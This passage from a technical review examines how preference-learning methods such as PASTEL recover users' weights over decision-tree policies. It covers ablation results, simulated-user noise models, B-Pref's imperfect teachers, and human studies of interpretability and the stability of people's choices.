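PASTEL recommended trees with clearly higher alignment scores than either baseline in both environments, averaging 0.987 in CartPole and 0.977 in PotholeWorld. It also improved faster over the course of the questions. In PotholeWorld, RDPS's early guesses were good, but it barely improved after that.

The comparison with VIPER shows little more than that a method with no information about a user's preferences serves that user less well. RDPS is a fairer baseline because it queries the user, but it neither learns weights nor generates new trees, and PASTEL does both. Finding out which of these differences matters requires testing PASTEL's components separately.

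Milani and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the true weights and each of the three estimates. They sorted the estimates from least to most similar and averaged over all users and seeds. In both environments, all three curves rose quickly and then flattened. They argue that the first few answers rule out badly wrong weights, and that more questions add little once an estimate is good enough to rank the available trees. That is plausible, but a fixed step size could also cause a plateau, because each noisy answer keeps moving the estimate by about as much as the last one. The averages also can't show which of the three estimates is best for a real user, since sorting them requires the true weights.

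### Taking the algorithm apart

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a system at a time and see how much worse it gets. Milani and colleagues report these average alignment scores, with standard errors:

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| No evolutionary search | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
| All questions first, then search | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
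| No Pareto filter | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
| Random questions | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |

Choosing questions at random made almost no difference. The paper describes a minor drop in both environments, but in CartPole the random version scored slightly higher, and in PotholeWorld the difference of 0.006 is about the size of the sampling error. So the experiments provide no real evidence that the rule for choosing questions helps. It might still help in the first few rounds, which a single score per version wouldn't show. The Pareto filter may also have already provided most of the benefit, because any two trees on the frontier with different features involve a trade-off. Without the filter, scores fell by 0.010 and 0.023. Random questions are common in this field, and eight of the algorithms Quadt and colleagues review use them.

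The evolutionary search made the largest difference in CartPole. Without it, PASTEL could only recommend one of VIPER's original trees, and the score fell by 0.10.

The most surprising result is the 0.716 scored by the version that asks all 40 PotholeWorld questions about the original trees and only then searches for new ones. The version with no search, which also asked only about the original trees, scored 0.935, so too little searching is unlikely to explain the lower score. The estimated weights seem to have been good enough for choosing among the original trees but misleading as a guide to new ones.

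For example, suppose every original tree uses lane 2, and one feature records whether a tree does. No question can then test that feature, so each estimate keeps the weight it started with. As with depth and leaf count among full trees, this is harmless until different trees become available. Once the search can make trees that avoid lane 2, it may favour or reject them based on a weight that is only a guess. In the full version of PASTEL, such trees would appear in later questions, and the user's answers could correct the weight.

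Milani and colleagues give a similar explanation. The original PotholeWorld trees cover the good regions poorly, so the user spends every question on mediocre trees and a worse preference model guides the search. In CartPole, the original trees were varied enough that asking all the questions first did not hurt performance. The evidence for alternating therefore comes from only one of the two environments. The standard error of 0.047 is about ten times as large as those of the other PotholeWorld versions, which suggests that asking first hurt performance badly in some runs and only slightly in others.

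An interactive search can also go wrong if it relies too heavily on an early estimate of the user's preferences. Quadt and colleagues compared their algorithm, which learns a tree-shaped utility as it searches, with two others on synthetic problems. Their algorithm narrowed its search more cautiously than the other two. Its final population was slightly worse on average, but it was better at finding the solution that the simulated user liked most.

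### Who the 35 users are

With weights in steps of 0.25, four of the 35 simulated users put weight on only one feature, 18 on two, 12 on three, and one on all four. With steps of 0.1, there would be 286 users, and 84 of them would put weight on all four. The coarse grid keeps the number of runs manageable, but it hardly tests the method on people who balance several concerns.

Fifteen of the 35 simulated users give reward no weight. To them, a CartPole tree that drops the pole immediately is as good as one that balances it for 500 steps, as long as the other features are the same. Few real users would agree. These users also make VIPER look worse, since it chooses by reward alone. The grid of users comes from a standard technique for exploring trade-offs and covers the possible weights evenly. Averaging over it treats all 35 kinds of user as equally common, and there is no reason to think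 they are.

The Pareto filter assumes which direction of each feature users prefer. This is safe for reward and usually reasonable for depth, but much less safe for a feature such as whether the tree tests the cart's position. One user may insist on that test, while user 2 distrusts the sensor. If the filter assumes that testing position is good, and two trees are otherwise equal, it removes the tree that user 2 would prefer. User 2 then can't correct the assumption, because they are never asked to compare the two trees. One remedy would be to ask about such a pair before any filtering, which would add one or two questions per doubtful feature.

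### The noise test

Milani and colleagues tested whether PASTEL copes with inconsistent answers by running it on CartPole with three values of β, which they label easy (10), medium (30) and hard (50). PASTEL beat both baselines at all three. However, in the paper's formula for users' answers, a larger β makes answers more consistent. If two trees differ in utility by 0.05, a user under this formula picks the better one 62% of the time at β = 10, 82% at β = 30 and 92% at β = 50.

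Under that formula, the setting labelled "hard" has the least noise, and the noisiest setting is β = 10, the value used in the main experiments. The test would then show that PASTEL keeps its lead when users answer more consistently than in the main experiments, but not whether it does so when they answer less consistently, which one would want to know before trying the method on people.

### Why no people took part

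Milani and colleagues chose synthetic answers to make experiments easier and to avoid burdening people with a premature study. They wanted to learn how to build preferences into policy generation, and for the preference model itself they relied on assumptions that others had studied well. They consider deciding when to involve users part of responsible AI development.

This is a fair reason to test the search on simulated users first. For example, a study with dozens of people would have been a wasteful way to discover that asking all the questions up front can fail. But testing on simulated users leaves the preference model untested for this kind of choice. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not capture the variety of real users' views, and they recommend application-grounded studies next, partly to find out how best to present the trees.

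The PASTEL paper lists other limitations. The method assumes that preferences are linear and don't change over time. What counts as interpretable depends on a person's background, experience and knowledge of the field, which the features leave out. A user might misunderstand what the questions are for, the learned weights might represent the user badly, or the final tree might not satisfy the preferences it was meant to. An interpretable tool can also give people a false sense of understanding, and some may trust it just because it is labeled interpretable.

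The main safeguard is to let users check the result. They can see the learned weights, the features of each tree on the frontier, and which tree each of the three estimates voted for. This works only for users who can tell what a weight means, and no one in the experiments had to interpret one.

The system also has to be fast enough for people to use. A run with 20 questions took about 5 minutes, or an average of 15 seconds of computing per question, which a person could probably tolerate. RDPS took about 1 minute. These times don't include reading, because simulated users answer instantly, and a person would have to read two new trees for each question.

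## How accurate is recovery when the true preferences are known?

Researchers score a method's estimate of a simulated user's preferences in three ways:

- Weight error is the distance or angle between the estimated and true weights.
- Accuracy on new choices is the share of fresh comparisons for which the estimated weights predict the user's choice.
- Regret is the true utility of the best available policy minus that of the policy the method recommends.

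An estimate of a user's weights can predict every choice correctly and still be far from the true weights. Ge and colleagues prove that weights can stay unknown even when a user never errs, using a case in which every pair contains one option that is better on every feature. Any nonnegative weights then predict every choice correctly. A method could score 100% on new pairs of this kind while estimating (0, 1) for a user whose weights are (1, 0).

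Noise also limits accuracy on new choices. In one experiment, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scales the simulated user's reward so that the average preference probability is 0.9, so even someone who knew the true reward would correctly predict only about 90% of that user's answers. Ge and colleagues avoid this ceiling by checking the estimate against the true utility instead of the noisy answers, which is possible only in simulation.

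The right measure of accuracy depends on what the estimate is for. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox for tuning robots to an operator's taste, separates the goal of finding the behaviour the operator likes best from the goal of learning how the operator values the whole range of behaviours. For the first, it draws a utility function at random from the posterior and tries the behaviours this function rates highest. For the second, it picks questions by information gain. Asking about behaviours the operator probably dislikes does little for the first goal, so a program that pursues only that goal may learn little about them.

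### From an angle to a share of choices

For one idealised set of questions, the error in the estimated weights directly determines accuracy. Let φ be the angle between the true weights θ and the estimate θ̂, and suppose that the feature difference x between two policies is equally likely to point in any direction.

1. The two weight vectors disagree about a pair when θ·x and θ̂·x have opposite signs.
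2. Only the part of x that lies in the plane containing θ and θ̂ affects those signs. Since x has no favoured direction, this part is equally likely to point anywhere around a circle.
3. θ favours the first policy on the half of the circle centred on θ, and θ̂ does so on the half centred on θ̂.
4. Turning a half circle through φ leaves two wedges, each φ wide, in which only one of the two vectors favours the first policy. Together they cover 2φ out of 2π.

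The share of choices on which the vectors disagree is therefore φ/π, however many features there are. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so one prediction in ten is wrong. At an angle of 3 degrees, one in 60 is wrong.

The differences between real pairs of policies aren't spread evenly across all directions. With two features and no negative weights, two users can disagree only about trade-offs, because both will prefer a policy that is better on both features. If a researcher removes the pairs without a trade-off, the share of disagreements doubles to 2φ/π, although the weights haven't changed. So the gap between an accuracy of 85% in one study and 75% in another may be due more to the questions than to the methods.

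### An error that costs nothing until a new policy appears

Suppose a user has true weights (0.8, 0.2), a method estimates (0.55, 0.45), and at first only policies P and Q exist.

| Policy | Features | True utility | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.9, 0.3) | **0.780** | 0.630 |
| Q | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.320 | 0.470 |
| R (added later) | (0.7, 0.65) | 0.690 | **0.678** |

The estimate is off by 25 degrees, which would make 14% of predictions wrong if the differences between paired policies were spread evenly over all directions. It still ranks P above Q correctly, as would any estimate with a weight above 0.417 on the first feature, so regret is zero when only P and Q are available. Ranking P above R requires a weight above 0.636, and the estimated weight is 0.55. When R is added, the method therefore recommends R instead of P, and the user loses 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09.

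A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. Write f* for the features of the best policy and f̂ for those of the recommended one. Then

regret = θ·(f* − f̂) = (θ − θ̂)·(f* − f̂) + θ̂·(f* − f̂)

In the example, the two terms are 0.1375 and −0.0475. The last term is never positive, because the method recommends the policy with the highest estimated utility. Regret therefore cannot exceed the length of the weight error times the length of the feature difference, so a small weight error guarantees low regret on any later set of policies too.

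This matters most for methods that keep generating policies. A search guided by θ̂ looks for policies that score highly under θ̂, and some of them will score highly because of the error in θ̂. Policy R is one of these, because the estimate gives its second feature more than twice the true weight. Regret can therefore be very low on the starting policies and then rise once the search adds new ones. PASTEL's poor result in PotholeWorld when all the questions came before the search fits this pattern. In the example, one question comparing P and R would rule out the estimate of 0.55, because a consistent user would pick P.

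Small errors do less damage when the frontier is crowded, because the wrongly chosen policy is likely to be close to the right one. If every profile of length 1 were available, an error of 25 degrees would reduce utility to about 10% below the best possible, and an error of 5 degrees would reduce it to 0.4% below.

### Six features and 20 simulated users

Zilberstein and colleagues measured weight error because they wanted reusable weights. Before their study with people, they ran each algorithm on the same 20 random weight vectors, with six features as in the transplant problem. They counted the questions each algorithm needed to reach a given accuracy, up to 250.

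| Algorithm | Questions needed with error-free answers |
|---|---|
| Random pairs, with cutting-plane updates | Target not reached within 250 |
| Sieving alone | Over 100 for strict targets |
| Cutting planes alone | Up to about 50 |
| Cutting planes, then sieving | Fewer than cutting planes, sieving or minimax regret |
| Binary search by Ge and colleagues | About the same as the two-phase method |

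The random baseline updates its estimate in the same way as the cutting-plane method, so it fails because of the questions it asks. Random questions barely reduced PASTEL's performance, and the different measures of success probably explain much of this difference. PASTEL only had to find a good tree, while Zilberstein and colleagues required all six weights to be nearly exact. That precision requires cuts close to the true weights, which random pairs seldom make.

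They then added noise, with a target error of 0.05. For each question, the simulated user draws a random number between −δ and δ, adds it to the utility of one option, and picks whichever option now has the higher utility. At δ = 0.1, an option that leads by 0.05 loses 25% of the time, and one that leads by more than 0.1 never loses. This is a lot of noise for these questions because, in the published settings, the cutting phase shows profiles at most 0.3 apart, so a user with six equal weights never sees a lead above about 0.12.

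At δ = 0.1, the cutting-plane and two-phase methods had errors below 0.35, measured as the distance between weight vectors of length 1. A distance of 0.35 is an angle of 20 degrees, or 11% wrong predictions by the formula above. If the true weights are spread evenly over all those that sum to 1, guessing equal weights without asking any questions gives an average distance of about 0.65. So the methods still learned a good deal at this noise level, but they remained far from the target.

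### Why binary search suffers most

Error grew fastest for the binary search, and under noise the two-phase method's error was 30% lower. Zilberstein and colleagues don't explain why, but the design of the binary search suggests a reason. It works through the dimensions of the weight space one at a time. In each, it asks a question that splits the remaining range in half, keeps the half the answer indicates, and permanently discards the other, even if the answer was wrong.

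Suppose there are two features, the profiles are 0.3 apart, and a user's true weight on the first feature is 0.6. The first question tests whether that weight is above or below 0.5. The two options differ by only 0.042 in value to this user, so at δ = 0.1 the user answers wrongly 29% of the time. After a wrong answer, the estimate can never rise above 0.5, even if every later answer is correct. The search needs few questions because it never checks an answer, but this also means it can't detect a mistake. The two-phase method's published settings include a small tolerance for wrong answers, and its cutting phase can return to a direction that still looks uncertain.

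Ge and colleagues' version for noisy users repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The number of repeats grows with 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are as far from the cut as the target error allows. For six features, a target of 0.05 and a Bradley–Terry user with β = 10, p₀ is about 0.556, and this factor alone is about 320. With β = 1, it is about 32,000. Repetition also assumes that the answers are independent, but a person who sees the same question again may remember their first answer and repeat it.

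A method can also tolerate wrong answers without asking the same question hundreds of times, for example by keeping a posterior distribution over the weights. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) assumes error-free answers, but it describes another option, a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that can treat a limited number of past answers as reversed.

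### How the experimenter's choice of noise sets the result

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses how consistent the user is, which largely determines how many answers a method needs. With a Bradley–Terry user, each answer to a close comparison adds about β²s²/4 to the curvature of the log-likelihood, where β is the user's consistency and s is the length of the feature difference. With two features, the typical error in the weights after n such answers is therefore about 2/(βs√n).

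For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2) and s = 0.3, the typical error after 40 answers is about 7 degrees if β = 10 and about 15 degrees if β = 5. Reaching 7 degrees at β = 5 takes 160 answers. Halving the user's consistency quadruples the number of answers needed for the same error, so "40 questions are enough" means little without the value of β and the scale of the features.

Two recent studies varied the noise while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a temperature T, which works like 1/β. If the simulated user gets a comparison right 90% of the time, doubling T lowers that to 75%. In a small grid-world test, raising T from 1 to 1.1 did not change the true reward that the method's policy earned, but doubling T reduced it.

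*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests a much larger set of answers. Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the square-root-logarithmic trend that the paper had found with perfect labels still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts this trend under noise only when there are more comparisons, and the suggested reason is that errors need more data to average out. A method for learning one person's preferences over trees can't rely on this averaging, because it may have only 20 to 40 answers.

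### Fitting the model that produced the answers

All the Bradley–Terry tests above are circular if the method also fits a Bradley–Terry model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) includes a particularly clear example of such a matched test. It draws a hidden direction θ* and scores each 50-step run by summing tanh(θ*·s) over the steps, where s lists a step's features and tanh is an S-shaped function. Simulated experts compare runs by a logistic rule with β set to 1 (reliable), 0 (random) or −1 (usually wrong). The learner then fits a score of exactly the same form, a sum of tanh(θ·s). The paper uses synthetic data so that the true ranking and each expert's type are known, which is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a method can tell the experts apart.

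Success in a matched test shows that the questions contain enough information to recover the weights, and how many answers the algorithm needs at a given level of noise. It doesn't show that people fit the model. A method that fails even when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to recover weights from people, who may violate several of them.

The match between a simulated user and an algorithm's assumptions can be less obvious than a shared formula. Zilberstein and colleagues' noisy user never misjudges a utility difference by more than δ, and their algorithm's tolerance for error assumes the same kind of bound. A Bradley–Terry user with β = 10 would pick the worse option 12% of the time when its utility is 0.2 lower, which their user with δ = 0.1 would never do. The test shows that their method handles small misjudgements better than binary search does, but it doesn't show how the method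 handles occasional large ones.

### Simulated teachers that break the match

One way round the problem is to leave the learning method alone and change how the simulated user answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made this into a standard test for methods that learn from comparisons of short runs. They argued that earlier tests with a perfect simulated teacher were unrealistic, and they added five imperfect ones:

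| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Finds the better run but reverses the answer at random | 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both runs earn too little reward | A reward threshold |
| Equal | Answers "equal" if the runs earn similar reward | A difference threshold |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the run | Each step back counts 0.9 times as much |

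With the myopic teacher, a step 20 steps before the end counts only 12% as much as the last one. Each teacher has a single fault, so that researchers can see each fault's effect separately. Lee and colleagues say that a single fault may not describe a real person exactly, but that users of the benchmark can combine faults.

B-Pref tested two methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learn a neural-network reward by assuming that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and neither takes the type of teacher as an input. The score for the walkers was the true reward the agent earned, as a share of what an agent trained directly on the true reward earned. The score for the arms was the success rate. Both scores measure how well the agent performs, so they are closer to regret than to weight error.

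Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and equal teachers. On the four-legged walker, one of the harder tasks, the skipping and equal teachers were even more useful than the perfect one. Both methods often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, which can give wrong answers. The stochastic teacher follows the model that the methods assume, so a correct model doesn't guarantee good results from a limited number of answers.

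The mistaken teacher causes a different problem. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which reuses these two teachers, points out that a stochastic teacher errs mainly on close comparisons, while a mistaken one errs equally often on easy and hard ones, so no reward function can explain its answers. When β times the utility gap is 6, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the teacher will pick the worse run about once in 400 comparisons. The mistaken teacher does so once in 10, so fitting the model shrinks its weights to make these errors more probable.

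The weights can shrink without changing direction. Suppose again that feature differences point in all directions equally often, and that the chance of each answer depends only on the true utility gap. Reflecting this set-up in any mirror that contains θ leaves it unchanged. Because the best-fitting weights are unique, each of these reflections must leave them unchanged too, so they must lie along θ. With enough answers, a Bradley–Terry fit would therefore find the right direction even though its response model is wrong. Evenly spread questions can make a method look more robust than it would be with the uneven pairs that real trees provide.

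### Errors that depend on the features

Later work has extended these teachers to other kinds of feedback and other kinds of error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five to feedback in which a user judges one stretch of behaviour as good or bad instead of comparing two. It defines two noise levels. At the higher level, β falls from 1 to 0.5, the mistake rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the skipping rate rises from 10% to 25%.

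*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates teachers whose errors depend on the features of what they are judging, rather than just making the same errors more common. This removes the symmetry that preserved the direction of the estimated weights.

Suppose half the questions compare trees that differ only in reward, and half compare trees that differ only in simplicity. The user cares equally about both, so β times the utility gap is 1.5 in every question and the user picks the better tree 82% of the time. Now suppose that trees are hard to read, so the user also reverses 20% of the answers about simplicity and picks the simpler tree only 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit would estimate 1.5 for reward and 0.80 for simplicity. The estimated direction of the weights would be off by 17 degrees, and collecting more answers would not remove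 this error. If the user reversed 20% of the answers of both kinds, both estimates would be 0.80 and the direction would be correct.

The fitted model would give simplicity barely half the weight of reward, when the user just finds simplicity harder to judge. A recommendation based on these weights could give up too much simplicity for a small gain in reward. This problem would never appear in a simulation that uses the same mistake rate for every question, so a realistic simulated user for choices between trees needs an error pattern taken from people who have read such trees.

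## Do people judge interpretable policies as simulated users do?

The usual simulated user uses only the features on the experimenter's list, answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, and keeps the same weights throughout. Real users may not do any of this. No people took part in the tests of PASTEL, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks, in which people worked through formulas or classification trees, compared clips of a delivery van, or decided which of two patients should get a kidney.

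### Reading one path or the whole tree

Depth and leaf count, two of PASTEL's four features, roughly match two reading tasks. Someone who wants to know what a tree will do in one situation follows a single path, and the depth limits how long that path can be. Someone who wants to know everything the tree might do has to read every branch, so the number of leaves matters more. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from Zachary Lipton's work on interpretability and turn it into two measurements that need no participants. They time how long a computer takes to choose an action for the first task, and count the bytes in the policy's code for the second.

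Policies can be compared by running time and program size only if they are all written in the same way. Software for neural networks can do many multiplications at once, while a tree runs one test after another. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type scored almost the same whatever their size, which contradicts user studies in which model size affected how interpretable people found the models. After the rewriting, trees were more interpretable than neural networks by running time, but by program size some networks were more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters.

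The running times agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. But this agreement is about classes of model, so it doesn't show which of two trees a person would find easier to read. When the two measurements disagree, only people can say which one matters to them.

Depth can also be a misleading measure of the effort needed for the single-path task. Suppose a tree has ten levels but settles 90% of situations with its first test. A reader follows at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 tests per decision on average, compared with 4 in a full tree of four levels. The ten-level tree would be better by average running time, but a simulated user who only dislikes depth would choose the four-level tree.

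### What makes a formula hard to follow

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) measured people's understanding directly, using an online survey about 1,000 mathematical formulas they had generated. For some questions, respondents had to identify a formula's output or graph. For others, they had to identify how the formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays within bounds. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, giving 2,672 answers.

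The survey's measure of interpretability is the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If people get 80% of the questions about a formula right and their rescaled confidence averages two thirds, the formula scores 53%. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same features, dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, and fitted a linear model to the remaining 73:

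score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (size) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (consecutive non-arithmetic operations)

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. The last term covers cases such as the sine of a square root.

Using a plus sign to add another variable to a formula increases its size by two and lowers the score by 0.9. Applying a sine increases the size by only one but lowers the score by at least 4.1. A simulated user who judges formulas by size would prefer the one with the sine, although the survey suggests people would find that formula much harder to follow. A tree's leaf count also doesn't measure how hard each test is to understand.

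The linear model explained a little over half of the variation in scores on groups left out of the fitting (R² = 0.545). Some of the remaining variation is sampling error, because the smallest groups had only ten answers, but some probably comes from properties that the four features miss. The averaging also hides differences between people. Virgolin and colleagues then used the fitted score to guide an evolutionary search for readable formulas. They judged readability by inspecting the results themselves, so nobody tested whether optimising the score produces formulas that other people find easier.

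### What the features leave out of a tree

Researchers who study classification trees have raised similar doubts about size. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) examines how comprehensibility is affected by the number of leaves, the depth, the branching factor (how many branches leave each node) and the way the tree is drawn. It also distinguishes the depth of the tree from the depth of the question, which is how far down the tree a reader must look to answer it. It argues that learning algorithms usually reduce comprehensibility to complexity, which can lead to over-simple models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. *Comprehensibility of classification trees*, which develops a survey for measuring comprehensibility, makes the same criticism and cites user studies in support.

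None of PASTEL's features describes how a tree is drawn or worded. A policy could also appear as a table or a list of rules, and *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compares how well inexperienced users understand these formats. If the format affects how hard a policy is to read, weights learned from drawings of trees may not apply to the same policies printed as rules.

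*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) uses decision sets, which are lists of if–then rules, and varies several properties separately, including the number of lines, the number of terms in each output, and whether a recurring combination of conditions gets its own name. The hypotheses were that longer explanations would slow readers down and that named combinations would speed them up, although readers also have to learn what each name means. In a CartPole tree, for example, "falling left" could stand for "leans left and is turning left". The tree would then need fewer tests, and the policy would behave the same.

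### Understanding a policy and liking it

A person can understand a tree and still reject it. User 2, for example, can easily read a test on the cart's position but distrusts the position sensor. Surveys that score correct answers measure whether people can use a model, but PASTEL's weights are supposed to describe what people want.

*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) came closer to asking for preferences. Its method, ML-PIE, evolves formulas while a user repeatedly picks the more interpretable of two. A neural network learns from these choices to estimate interpretability from six features of each formula, and its estimates guide the evolution. The network is first trained on scores from the 2020 survey formula, so its estimates start out much the same for every user. The program then asks the user about the formulas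 whose estimated scores are most uncertain.

In experiments with 61 participants, people tended to prefer the formulas evolved for them over formulas found with a general measure of interpretability. This supports learning weights for each user instead of applying one formula to everyone. The learned estimates could also be very different for different users, but that is weaker evidence that tastes differ, because two people with the same taste would also give different noisy answers and so train different networks. The screen showed each formula's size under it, which may have led people to rely more on size when judging.

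These participants chose the formula they found more interpretable, which may not be the one they would use. Someone might also prefer a model because it is believable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) examines this plausibility, which may conflict with shortness. A clinician could find a rule with two familiar symptoms more convincing than a shorter rule with one obscure measurement. A simulated user with a negative weight on length would always choose the shorter rule if the two performed equally well.

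A study of CartPole trees could separate these motives by asking each participant to predict the actions of several trees, which measures understanding, and then to choose between trees. The researcher could fit the weights twice, once with the usual features and once with the participant's prediction score for each tree added. If the weight on leaves shrinks towards zero when the score is included, people probably avoid large trees because they can't follow them, and a better drawing might change their choices. If the weight stays the same, they dislike large trees for some other reason.

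### What people respond to in a clip

Even if the feature list is right, the response model may be wrong. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this by telling people what to value. A delivery van moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. On an ordinary cell, a move loses 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The final dataset has 1,812 answers from 50 people, after excluding "can't tell" answers and participants who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it.

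Most methods that learn from clips assume that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. The paper proposes that they compare regret instead. Here regret means the total that the actions in a clip throw away, compared with the best possible driving from the same starting point. If every move has a certain outcome, it equals

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

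where V is the most the van could still earn from a given cell. Suppose the van starts ten moves from its destination on a road that costs 1 point per move. The best it can do is make nine moves at −1 and a last one at +50, so V(start) is 41.

| Clip | Rewards in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the destination | −3 | 44 | 0 |
| Three moves away from it | −3 | 38 | 6 |

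A user who compares partial returns would pick each clip half the time, while one who compares regrets, with β = 1, would pick the first clip 99.8% of the time.

The regret model fitted people's answers better than the partial return model did. On answers not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer people gave. Regret improved on guessing by nearly twice as much as partial return did, but neither model predicted individual answers well. No model could have reached a loss of zero, because each "same" answer adds at least 0.69.

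The difference also affected what agents learned. When the researchers split the answers into sets of about 18 to 90, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With much larger sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving. These results include a second batch of answers that the researchers collected solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model led to driving worse than random moves.

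Partial return also has a problem that more data can't fix. If every ordinary move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, the best policy would be to drive around forever. But the partial returns of two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, so a user who compares partial returns would give the same answers. Regret changes along with the best policy, so a user who compares regrets would answer differently.

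Both models use the same logistic curve and differ only in what goes into it. They make the same predictions when a user compares the average results of whole policies from the same starting points, because V(start) is the same for both policies and cancels out. The regret model therefore isn't an alternative to PASTEL's response model. But in the experiment, people who knew the value of every move still responded to where the clip left the van, which isn't part of the sum. People who see a tree's score and depth could likewise respond to something that isn't in θ·f.

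The same design would work for trees. An experimenter could pay participants according to a fixed formula, such as 1 cent per 5 points of reward minus 10 cents per level of depth, and ask them to choose between trees. The experimenter would know their weights, as with a simulated user, but the mistakes would be those of real people.

### Answers that depend on the other questions

A Bradley–Terry user's answer depends only on the two options in the question. A context effect occurs when something else changes a person's answer, such as an option they saw earlier.

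Suppose a user is undecided between tree B, with 450 points and two levels, and tree C, with 490 points and three levels. The program then adds a tree with 440 points and two levels. B has more points than the new tree at the same depth, while C has more points but is deeper. The new tree shouldn't affect the choice between B and C, but it may make B more appealing. If the user now picks B more often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices will show a stronger preference for shallow trees. Because the program chooses which trees to show, it could record the effects of its own choices as the user's preferences.

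*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment on choices of this general kind. Chan and colleagues found that people's judgements about who should get a kidney varied with the feedback they received and with its source. This conflicts with a response model in which choices depend only on the features of the two options. It doesn't show that an extra tree would change anyone's choice, because the effect came from feedback and not from other options.

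### Asking the same question again

A simulated user's weights never change. To measure how stable people's answers are, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, each describing two patients by the same few features. In the larger of two studies, these were years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, time spent waiting, expected working hours and obesity level. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

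Of the 82 people recruited for this study, the analysis included the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. A participant's stability on a question is the share of their answers that favored the patient they chose more often. Average stability was above 99% on three questions where almost everyone agreed, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on three where people disagreed. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six questions. In a smaller study with 19 participants, stability was higher, at 89.7% on the one truly controversial question. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgement.

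The measure always counts the more frequent choice, so the scale doesn't start at zero. Someone who made 20 choices by flipping a coin would score about 59% on average.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one of the controversial questions, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, while the others took 9.1. Accidental selections don't explain them either, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to revise it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients wasn't decisive, because participants were almost perfectly consistent on one question where the patients differed in five ways.

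How close the two options are explains more of the instability in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights for each participant and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients in that person's utility. On the controversial questions, answers were more stable when the gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is partly built in, because the fit includes the repeated answers, and answering a question inconsistently pulls its estimated gap towards zero. This effect is probably modest, since each repeated question supplied at most 20 of a participant's 600 answers.

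A Bradley–Terry user would show the same pattern. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time answers that question like a simulated user whose utility gap, multiplied by β, is about 1.8. A person can therefore change their answer to one question in seven and still have fixed weights, though such changes limit how accurately any model can predict new answers.

This instability also makes it harder to choose questions because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, people are least stable on the close decisions that reveal the most about their preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) similarly concludes that how well methods that choose their own questions work depends on what they assume about people's preferences and on how much people's answers vary.

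### Do the weights themselves change?

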